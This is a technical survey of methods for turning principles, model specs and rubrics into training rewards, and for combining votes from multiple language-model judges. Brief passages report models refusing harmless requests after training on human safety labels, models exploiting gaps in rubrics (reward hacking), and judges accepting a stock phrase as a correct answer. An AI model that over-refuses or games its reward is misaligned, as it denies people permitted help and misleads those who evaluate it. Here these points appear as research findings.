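Narrow rules can favor the wrong answer when the context changes what a good answer is. Li and colleagues describe a user who wanted replies in the style of Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. One of the selected rules called for a respectful and polite tone, so the label favored the friendlier reply over the sarcastic one. The researchers consider this choice intuitive, but a fan of the show would probably disagree. Rewording the politeness rule would not help much unless the user's request could outrank it.

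For this reason, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives each rule and instruction a level of authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can override. Nobody can override the rules against helping to build a bomb. The 2022 constitution had no such ranking, so when two of its principles conflicted, which one applied depended on the random draw.

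In the same essay, OpenAI argues that explicit rules will remain necessary as models improve. A capable model can often do without detailed instructions in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all of those choices, and people would have no text to dispute. OpenAI concedes that some rules did become unnecessary, such as one in an older version of the Spec that told models to show their work before answering problems that require calculation. Newer models learn to do this in training. The argument is based on experience, not an experiment, but it fits the 2023 result that a strong model can infer a lot from a broad principle, and its developer still needs specific principles to settle contested cases.

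### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about training

The 2022 paper used a list of sentences. Both companies now publish long documents, and their accounts of how the text enters training have become less exact. The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says the company used the text in two places, the critique-and-revision stage and the AI feedback for reinforcement learning. Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic uses the text "at various stages of the training process" and that Claude itself uses it to create training data. This data includes conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses.

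The rankings are the closest equivalent to the 2022 comparisons. In its description, Anthropic doesn't say how many rankings there are, whether Claude ranks responses by the whole document or by one passage at a time, or how a ranking becomes a label. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many cases any one sentence decides, though they can for each of the 16 principles of 2022. The 2026 text of *Claude's constitution* also applies only to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

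On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and showing care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance and moves toward general principles, but it keeps the ranking of instructions.

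In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in substance to the old one. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what to do in hard cases. OpenAI had said in March that good examples often lie close to a decision boundary, so if he is right, many of the new ones don't help with the cases they were written for.

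OpenAI discloses less about training than Anthropic. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consisted mostly of direct instructions to the model, but the company's March 2026 essay describes people as the primary audience and calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI leaves exact training recipes out of the Spec because they may change while the desired behavior stays the same, and says that no single method teaches everything in the document. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new ways to train models on the five values and will share results later. These sources leave unclear whether a judge labels training examples using the Spec's own wording, a summary or separate rules derived from it.

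Other developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance for writing them.

OpenAI has said more about how it tests models against the Spec. For its public test suite, researchers wrote prompts with the help of models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. A grader model then decides whether a response complies. OpenAI found that grading was more accurate when the grader also received a short rubric for each prompt, even though in theory the Spec should be enough. For example, a rubric might state that an ideal response is a single haiku and that anything else fails.

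## Rubrics: weighted criteria as a score

OpenAI's grader probably did better with a short rubric because "is the response a single haiku?" leaves less to interpret than the whole Model Spec. OpenAI researchers had earlier built a training reward from small questions like this. Their method, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024), is still the closest thing in chatbot training to a labeling-function system. A model applies many narrow rules, and fitted weights combine the results.

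### Splitting a policy into statements

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" lets the judge decide what counts as harm. Human annotators have the same freedom when their instructions are vague. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, annotators ranking replies about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people in other countries.

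Mu and colleagues observed that language models are less accurate when they apply a long, layered policy than when they answer one specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology. A policy written for annotators might give 7 points to a refusal with a short apology, deduct one point for each flaw, such as judgmental language, and give 1 point to any response with disallowed content.

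They therefore split their policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a response to at least some part of the request". Which propositions are desirable depends on the type of response that the policy calls for:

- A hard refusal, for example to a request for malware, should contain a brief apology and a statement of inability to help, and nothing else.
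- A soft refusal, for someone who talks about self-harm, should acknowledge the person's feelings and gently encourage them to seek help.
- A safe request should get a full answer, even if it sounds dangerous.

Ranking rules then sort responses into five classes, from "ideal" down to "contains disallowed content". For a malware request, a judgmental refusal ranks below a polite refusal but above a response with working malware.

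### From statements to a reward

A language model grader reads the conversation and one proposition and answers yes or no. Its probability of "yes" is called a feature, written φ. The software also multiplies together the probabilities for each class and rescales the five products to sum to 1, which gives five more features. Hard refusals have 20 features in all, soft refusals 23 and full answers 18.

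The reward is a weighted sum of these features, added to the score of an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The reward model had learned only from human judgments of helpfulness, on conversations without unsafe requests, so the features supply the safety policy.

To fit the weights w, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, it wrote one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws and one response with the disallowed content. The ranking rules put these in order, so nobody had to label them. For every pair, the fitting procedure then computes a penalty:

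penalty = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

Suppose the reward model scores a polite refusal 1.5 and a scolding one 2.0. The penalty is then 1.5, and it reaches zero once the weighted features favor the polite refusal by 1.5 points. With so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

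This reward scores responses directly during reinforcement learning, whereas the 2022 constitution worked through a preference model trained on the judge's labels. That extra step can distort the policy. When Mu and colleagues trained a comparison model on human safety labels, its first version refused every safe request in their test. Only a third of the labeled examples for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand and retrain. The rules penalize a needless refusal whenever the model produces one, so they don't depend on how many bad refusals the labeled data contains.

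### How well the rules worked

To tune the grader's prompts, the researchers hand-labeled 518 responses. Larger graders were more accurate on this gold set, with average accuracy rising from 43.8% for the smallest to 68.1%, 74.8% and then 93.6% for the largest, which was about as big as GPT-4. Accuracy on some questions was far below average. The second-largest grader was right only 29% of the time about whether a response said it couldn't comply, although a smaller one was right 94% of the time. Even the largest grader's accuracy ranged from 83%, on whether a response fully complied, to almost 100%, on threatening language.

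Members of the research team then compared three trained models without knowing which was which. The table gives percentages, and F1 here combines the first two columns.

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

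The model trained on human labels lost points by refusing harmless requests, including one for advice on stealing a base in baseball. The rule-trained model led the helpfulness-only model by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, and only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal. Those two models differed more clearly on a test of 790 unsafe prompts from real users. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the training, rated 95.2% of the rule-trained model's responses safe, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model. The model trained on human labels scored highest on this test, at 98.8%. A developer who cares much more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals could reasonably have chosen the human labels.

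Mu and colleagues expected their method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where explicit rules for good work are hard to write. Researchers have since extended the method to open-ended questions by writing new criteria for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and groups Mu and colleagues' 2024 system with today's medical rubrics because both reduce each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no statement.

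### Scoring an answer against its own rubric

A prompt-specific rubric lists criteria such as "Addresses the fear of needles", which is useful only for the few prompts that mention that fear, whereas "Contains a short apology" is useful for thousands. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things an answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends a separate call to the judge for every criterion, because when a judge rates several qualities at once, its rating of one tends to affect its ratings of the others.

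Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (positive weights of criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, uses a different denominator. It adds the points for all criteria met, including the negative ones, and divides by the total points of all the positive criteria.

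The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is scared of needles. Four of its sample criteria are enough to compare the formulas: explaining why she needs insulin (+5), explaining how to monitor her safety (+7), addressing her fear of needles (+6) and inventing clinical information (−8).

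| Answer | Points | Reward between 0 and 1 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does all three things and invents nothing | 18 | 26/26 = 1.00 | 18/18 = 1.00 |
| Ignores the fear of needles | 12 | 20/26 = 0.77 | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| Does all three things but invents a test result | 10 | 18/26 = 0.69 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Says only "ask your doctor" | 0 | 8/26 = 0.31 | 0/18 = 0 |

For any single prompt, both formulas rank the answers in the same order, as they do with these four, because each only shifts or rescales the same point total. But the first formula gives the empty answer 0.31 for avoiding a mistake, so rubrics with many negative criteria give higher scores to answers that do little.

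Under either formula, an answer with an invented test result keeps more than half the marks. Good points can make up for a serious fault unless the fault's weight is very large. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, limits this by giving no credit to an answer below a coverage threshold calibrated by physicians. An answer that meets only a few easy criteria therefore earns nothing, but a thorough answer with one dangerous error could still pass.

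Some criteria can't be judged from the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge return "cannot assess", and one of their settings then drops the criterion from the score. This restores the option to abstain, which the 2022 constitution lacked.

### HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover context, communication and instruction following.

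Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. The gap is hard to attribute to medical skill, because busy doctors write brief answers, which miss many completeness criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the later HealthBench Professional, which has 525 questions from clinicians, adjusts scores for length.

GPT-4.1 is the grader. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that the grader's agreement with physicians has a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709, close to physicians' agreement with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. Both figures come from 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the part of HealthBench that the second study reused, 85% of the criteria applied to a single conversation, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the grader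 judges most criteria.

### Training on prompt-specific rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with 7.5 criteria per question on average. During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

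The researchers compared two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a judge that graded responses without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% in HealthBench scores and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may reflect the model's preferences. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

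A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians' own rubrics were available, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's grade, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
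| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Model-written rubrics matched the physicians' when the model could see a good answer, but lost most of their advantage when it couldn't. Expert knowledge still mattered, but the reference answer could supply it instead of the criteria. A model can also learn to exploit gaps in a rubric during training, which Mahmoud and colleagues study in detail.

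### Who writes the criteria

Experts still write many rubrics by hand. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals shared the work. Two set the principles, seven wrote criteria, three checked the medical evidence and two settled disputes. Each criterion had to describe one behavior, and each medical claim needed a traceable source.

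Other developers give a language model similar instructions. The prompt in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) requires three to six specific criteria per question, such as "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" instead of "mentions the creatinine value". It also instructs the model to check the reference answer before copying its conclusions. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), the model that writes the rubric is given information about what later happened to the patient but must not mention it in the criteria, since the model being tested doesn't have access to it.

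A model can also derive rubrics from people's preferences. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) proposes criteria that explain why one response in a pair is better, then compresses them into a small core set. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model on such preferences to write rubrics for research reports. These rubrics average 13 criteria, about a fifth of which have negative weights.

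Chen and colleagues also describe a mixed approach in which people and models write rubrics together. One way to do this is to give the model examples of expert work. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, wrote rubrics that matched physicians' poorly when it had only the question. The rubrics improved when the software first retrieved physicians' rubrics for similar questions. They also found that judges told good answers from bad ones most reliably with question-specific criteria, because good and bad answers alike often satisfied the general ones. However, the test favored specific criteria because the bad answers came from a model that had followed rubrics for unrelated questions.

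A larger and newer model can propose most of what an expert would ask for and still produce a poor rubric. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 write criteria for reviewing the documents behind business deals. They asked it for criteria directly, and also had it read the contracts clause by clause, follow each company or person across documents, and check whether stated facts appeared in the analysis. A criterion might require the reviewer to notice that a report mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million while the attached schedule lists six worth $1.775 million.

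On four tasks held back from development, the full pool of candidates covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written. A rubric shouldn't include every candidate, so the system chose the 60 it judged best without seeing the professionals' rubric. Those 60 covered only 34.9% of the professionals' criteria, while a different 60 from the same pool would have covered the full 87.6%.

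The selection method explains much of this. It ranked a criterion higher when the pool contained many similar ones, so it favored repeated ideas over rare but important requirements. A better ranking method might close much of the gap. Searching the documents in a new way added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more criteria the same way added at most 1.5 points. The same model wrote the criteria and judged whether they matched the professionals' criteria, and no person checked its judgments.

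### Where the weights come from

Weighting every criterion equally is the simplest choice, but it can favor a wrong answer. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, while the other names the wrong city but adds a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing count equally, the wrong answer wins two to one. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because one recommendation can earn credit three times.

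To set the weights, Yang and colleagues ask a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and compute weights that fit the answers. If correctness counts three times as much as each of the other two criteria, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a correct answer that loses on the other two still wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Yang and colleagues report that the computed weights agreed with human preferences better than equal weights did on six benchmarks.

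Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from weights. They assigned 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls. Removing the categories raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Only 22% of their medical criteria were optional, so these were seldom numerous enough to outweigh the important ones.

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. The researchers suspect that models are bad at anticipating serious mistakes, but inconsistent wording may also have contributed. Pitfalls were supposed to describe good behavior, so that an answer earned points by meeting them. But one published example, about treating an acid imbalance, reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that took this literally would have rewarded an answer for leaving out the warning.

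Weights can also come from data. Mu and colleagues compared their fitted weights with hand-set ones that ran in equal steps from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. On mid-sized models the F1 scores were close, at 94.1 for the fitted weights, 93.1 for the hand-set weights, and 92.9 for the hand-set weights multiplied by ten. But only 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal style under the original hand-set weights, compared with 76.7% under the fitted ones. The original hand-set weights were probably too small to outweigh the reward model's scores. Multiplying them by ten raised the figure to 67.5% but also made the model refuse more safe requests. Fitting accounts for the reward model's scale automatically.

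If experts have already graded enough answers, regression can recover the weights they used. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions. They had the teaching assistants' total scores but not the weights of the criteria. For three of the questions, the recovered weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores, and most were close to whole numbers.

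Both kinds of fitting need criteria that recur across many answers, because a criterion written for one prompt provides too little data. *MetaRubric* (2026) avoids this problem by pooling criteria of similar severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and giving more weight during training to the groups that the model keeps failing.

| Weights | What they express | What they require |
|---|---|---|
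| Set by hand | How much each criterion matters to its author | A number or category for each criterion |
| Set by a model's comparisons | How much each criterion matters to the model | Two model calls for every pair of criteria |
| Fitted | What reproduces known rankings or grades | Ranked or graded answers, and recurring criteria |
| From a label model | How often each rule is right | Rules that vote on the same question |

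A label model can't supply a rubric's weights in the usual way. It treats disagreement between two labeling functions as evidence that one is wrong, because both estimate the same hidden label. But two rubric criteria can disagree and both be right, as when an answer explains insulin well but ignores the fear of needles. Agreement between criteria therefore doesn't show which matters more.

The judge's accuracy still affects how much each criterion in a rubric counts, even when nobody intends it to. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics in which the judge gives each criterion a continuous score. Suppose the judge's scores average 0.9 for answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 for those that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for a second, vaguer criterion. The difference is 0.8 for the first criterion and 0.2 for the second, so with equal weights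 the first has four times the influence.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by using true labels to rescale every criterion to the same difference. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling a criterion that the judge can barely assess also magnifies the judge's errors on it. The original imbalance had worked partly like a label model, giving less influence to criteria on which the judge was unsure. Limiting how far any single criterion could separate two answers did help.

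## Combining many principles and many judges

In most rubric systems, one judge applies every criterion, so a weakness in that judge can distort the whole score. One remedy is to use a label model to combine verdicts from several judges. This works if the judges answer the same question and make different mistakes, but language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

### Weaver, a label model for language-model judges

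Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a label model in which every voter is a language model. For each test question, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct writes 100 answers, and their system, Weaver, tries to pick a correct one. The voters, which they call verifiers, are 33 open models. Some are reward models, which output a number, and others are judges, which answer yes or no. Weaver works in six steps:

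1. It puts the scores on one scale by mapping each verifier's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1.
2. It turns each score into a vote, "right" or "wrong", using a cutoff chosen with the help of 5 to 10 labeled questions.
3. It drops verifiers that approve almost everything or almost nothing. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, a verifier's approval rate must also fall in that range.
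4. It estimates two accuracies for each remaining verifier: a, the share of correct answers it approves, and b, the share of wrong answers it rejects.
5. It weights the votes by these accuracies, computes the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability.
6. It trains a small model of about 400 million parameters to predict those probabilities from the question and answer alone, so that later questions don't need all 33 verifiers.

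Step 4 uses the same idea as the triplet formula for labeling functions, but fits all pairs of verifiers at once. If a share π of the answers is correct and two verifiers err independently, then

P(both approve) = π·a₁·a₂ + (1 − π)·(1 − b₁)·(1 − b₂)

The labeled questions supply π, and the votes supply the left-hand side. The software then searches for the accuracies that best reproduce both these rates for every pair and each verifier's approval rate.

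The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over four test sets in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and separately for GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the four.

| Method | Average | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's first answer | 68.4 | 42.9 |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Answer with the best average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1 | 41.3 |
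| Weaver | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| First answer from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 86.7 | 74.0 |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9 | 81.0 |

Weaver closes most of the gap between picking the most common answer and picking perfectly. Its weights account for only part of this gain. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with equal voting on the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Dropping uninformative verifiers also helps, and raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2% in a separate test.

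Weaver still needs a few labels. Replacing a fixed cutoff of 0.5 with one based on labeled questions raised the average from 79.0% to as much as 87.5%. The researchers also used known answers to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on training questions. Still, the votes on unlabeled answers contribute a lot. Weights fitted to 1% of the labels alone did about 20 points worse than weights fitted to all of them.

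The small model from step 6 keeps about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. It reduces the compute needed to check answers by 99.97%, and the total compute for generating and checking them by about 97%. Its training and test questions came from the same data sets, so it may do worse on a new kind of question.

In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write programs that check whether a room plan or poster matches its description. Weaver's filter was too weak for this task, and Weaver failed until the researchers also removed programs that did badly on about ten labeled layouts. To make the programs more varied, they had the model write a separate plan for each one before writing its code. With these changes, Weaver generally beat the other ways of combining the programs, and every way of combining them beat asking language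 models to judge the layouts directly.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

Weaver assumes that verifiers err independently once the true answer is fixed. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, then s, which is twice the accuracy minus one, is 0.4 for each. When their errors are independent, the average product of any two judges' votes is 0.16, and the triplet formula correctly gives 0.4.

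Now suppose that the first two always vote alike, perhaps because they are versions of the same model. Their average product is 1, and the other two products are still 0.16. The formula then gives:

s₁ = s₂ = √(1 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 1

s₃ = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16

By this estimate, the first two judges are 100% accurate and the independent one 58%. The label model therefore always outputs the matching pair's answer with complete confidence, and is wrong in 30% of cases. More unlabeled data wouldn't help, because the agreement rates in this example are already exact.

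Adding independent judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose there are five judges, each 70% accurate, and two of them always vote alike. Taking the median over all triplets gives the matching judges an estimated accuracy of 85% and the other three 70%. The pair then has a combined weight of 3.47, against 2.54 for the other three, so the pair determines the label even when all three disagree with it. The label model is therefore right 70% of the time, while a plain majority vote of the same judges would be right 78%.

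### How often judges make the same mistakes

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the scores of different verifiers. A low correlation between scores doesn't show that the verifiers' errors are independent. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, two judges with 70% accuracy and independent errors would have a correlation of 0.16 because both track the truth. An average of 0.03 suggests that many of the verifiers' scores carried little information about individual answers. It could also hide groups of similar models that fail together. The researchers themselves attribute the shrinking benefit of each added verifier to shared biases on hard questions.

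Their comparison of extra prompts with extra models is more informative. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each setup picked a correct answer.

| Judges | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, one prompt | 90.2 | 61.1 | 79.5 |
| Best judge, five prompts | 88.1 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Five best judges | 93.4 | 65.2 | 85.4 |

Asking the best judge in five different ways lowered its average score by 1.6 points, while using five different models raised it by 4.4. The reward models showed the same pattern. We would expect this if a model repeats most of its mistakes when someone rewords the question. In their text, Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead describe a gain of about one point from extra prompts, but the effect is small either way.

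But asking a new question is different from rewording an old one. In the 2022 spam experiment, ten questions about different features of a comment worked much better than one direct question, even though the same model answered them all. Applying several principles with one judge can therefore add information if the principles direct the judge to different evidence.

Large panels of different models also seem to share many errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. With each judge weighted by its accuracy on labeled pairs, the whole panel chose correctly 73.9% of the time, but the three most accurate judges did so 80.3% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the other 35 should have improved the result. More likely, the weaker judges shared mistakes, and the weighted vote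 counted each repeated mistake as new evidence.

Most of the judges on a panel can be wrong about the same input. *CARE* describes a test in which the answer to a question was just a stock phrase such as "Thought process:", and a majority vote of the judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help in such cases, because most of them would be wrong too.

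### Modeling the shared errors

One fix is to include the shared errors in the statistical model. CARE assumes that the judges' scores depend on hidden factors. One is the quality of the response, and the others are confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges' scores at once.

CARE separates the correlations among the judges' scores into direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model, and a few factors that affect many judges. The simpler version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. A second version, CARE-Tensor, uses the direct links to sort the judges into three roughly independent groups, then compares the groups much as the triplet formula compares three judges.

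The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method matched the human label, with panels of 11 to 20 small open models. The label model and the Dawid-Skene method both assume independent errors.

| Data set | Majority vote | Label model | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
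| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| SHP preferences | 62.6 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |

On the two PKU data sets, the methods that assume independence did 12 to 15 points worse than a plain majority vote, as the five-judge example would suggest. But they did better than a majority vote on toxic comments and summaries.

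CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six data sets, but CARE-SVD fell below it on three, and the two versions differed by 15 points on SHP. A developer without labels wouldn't know which version to trust. On six other data sets, where the judges gave numerical scores, CARE-SVD always had the lowest error. The largest improvement that *CARE* reports is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to a majority vote on one of these data sets. The reduction there was 9% relative to averaging the scores.

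CARE depends on quality being the strongest factor that the judges share. If length affected most judges' ratings more than quality did, CARE would treat length as quality and correct for quality as if it were a bias. The researchers suggest using a few human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk. On a set of peer reviews, one factor that CARE classed as a confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so it was probably a real bias.

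Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead model the links between individual judges. Ising models come from physics, where they describe how neighboring magnets tend to line up. Here the magnets are judges, and each pair has a number for how strongly a "yes" from one goes with a "yes" from the other. The log-odds of a true "yes" become:

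log-odds = constant + Σ cⱼ·Jⱼ + Σ dⱼₖ·Jⱼ·Jₖ

J is 1 if a judge votes yes and 0 if it votes no, so the last sum counts only pairs in which both vote yes. If two judges are especially prone to approve the same bad answers, their d is negative, and their two yes votes together count for less than they would separately. In a simpler version, the links between judges are equally strong whether the true label is yes or no, so the pair terms cancel and leave an ordinary weighted vote with corrected weights.

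Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions on six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, separate links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
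| Is the summary correct? | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

Modeling the links between judges scored 7 or 8 points higher than weighted voting on each task. The method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled examples per task. The full version estimates two links for each pair of judges, so six judges, which form 15 pairs, require 30 links. Weaver's 33 verifiers would form 528 pairs and require 1,056 links, which would probably take far more data to estimate.

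The same paper proves that adding judges can't always make up for ignoring the links between them. In its example, every judge is better than chance, but the judges tend to vote together on items whose true label is "yes". Usually nearly all of them vote yes, but sometimes nearly all vote no. A method that assumes independence treats a near-unanimous "no" as overwhelming evidence, and the share of items it gets wrong this way doesn't shrink to zero as the panel grows. The Ising model gets these items right because, in this example, judges are nearly unanimous only when the true label is "yes". Real judges are also likely to be nearly unanimous on many clear "no" cases, and then the votes alone couldn't distinguish a mistaken "no" from a correct one.

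### Using labels to calibrate the panel

Li argues for keeping every judge and using expert labels to learn how much weight to give each vote, rather than using the labels to pick the best few judges and drop the rest. Someone who knew exactly how the votes relate to the truth could ignore a useless vote, so an extra judge can never make the best possible prediction worse. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a negative weight reverses its votes.

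In Li's method, a judge that gets c of n labeled cases right receives the weight ln((c+1)/(n−c+1)), so a judge with 21 of 30 right has a weight of 0.79. A curve with three adjustable parameters then converts the weighted total into a probability. This step is meant to correct the overconfidence caused by counting shared errors several times.

Li reports that on four benchmarks, with panels of 38 to 174 judges, the full panel gave better probabilities after calibration than the top three or top five judges. These results look too good to rely on. The reported loss on JudgeBench implies that the calibrated panel typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98%, although its weighted vote was right only 74% of the time. Calibrating with a curve that rescales a single score can't add that much information. The data may have listed the correct answer in the same position for every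 pair, and the curve could have learned to favor that position.

The theoretical argument still holds, but it assumes the developer already knows how the votes relate to the truth. In practice the developer has to estimate that relationship, and with few labels and many judges that err on the same cases, a small panel can do better than the full one, as the top three did on JudgeBench before calibration. It therefore makes sense to compare the full panel with a smaller one on labeled cases that weren't used to set the weights.

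### Judges that apply different principles

All these methods assume that the judges are estimating the same thing. Judges that apply different principles are estimating different things, so their weights have to come from someone's preferences, as the weights of a rubric's criteria do.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten judges a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. They trained a small neural network to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 49.8% for a plain average of the judges and 35.3% for the best single judge. A simple linear fit explained 54.4%, so most of the gain over the average didn't require a neural network.

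The ratings came from a language model rather than people. The model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one chosen at random for each answer. When the researchers used the average rating of all 14 characters instead, a similar model explained 69.5% of the variation. Much of the variation that the judges had failed to predict therefore came from disagreement among the characters, which better judges couldn't have removed.

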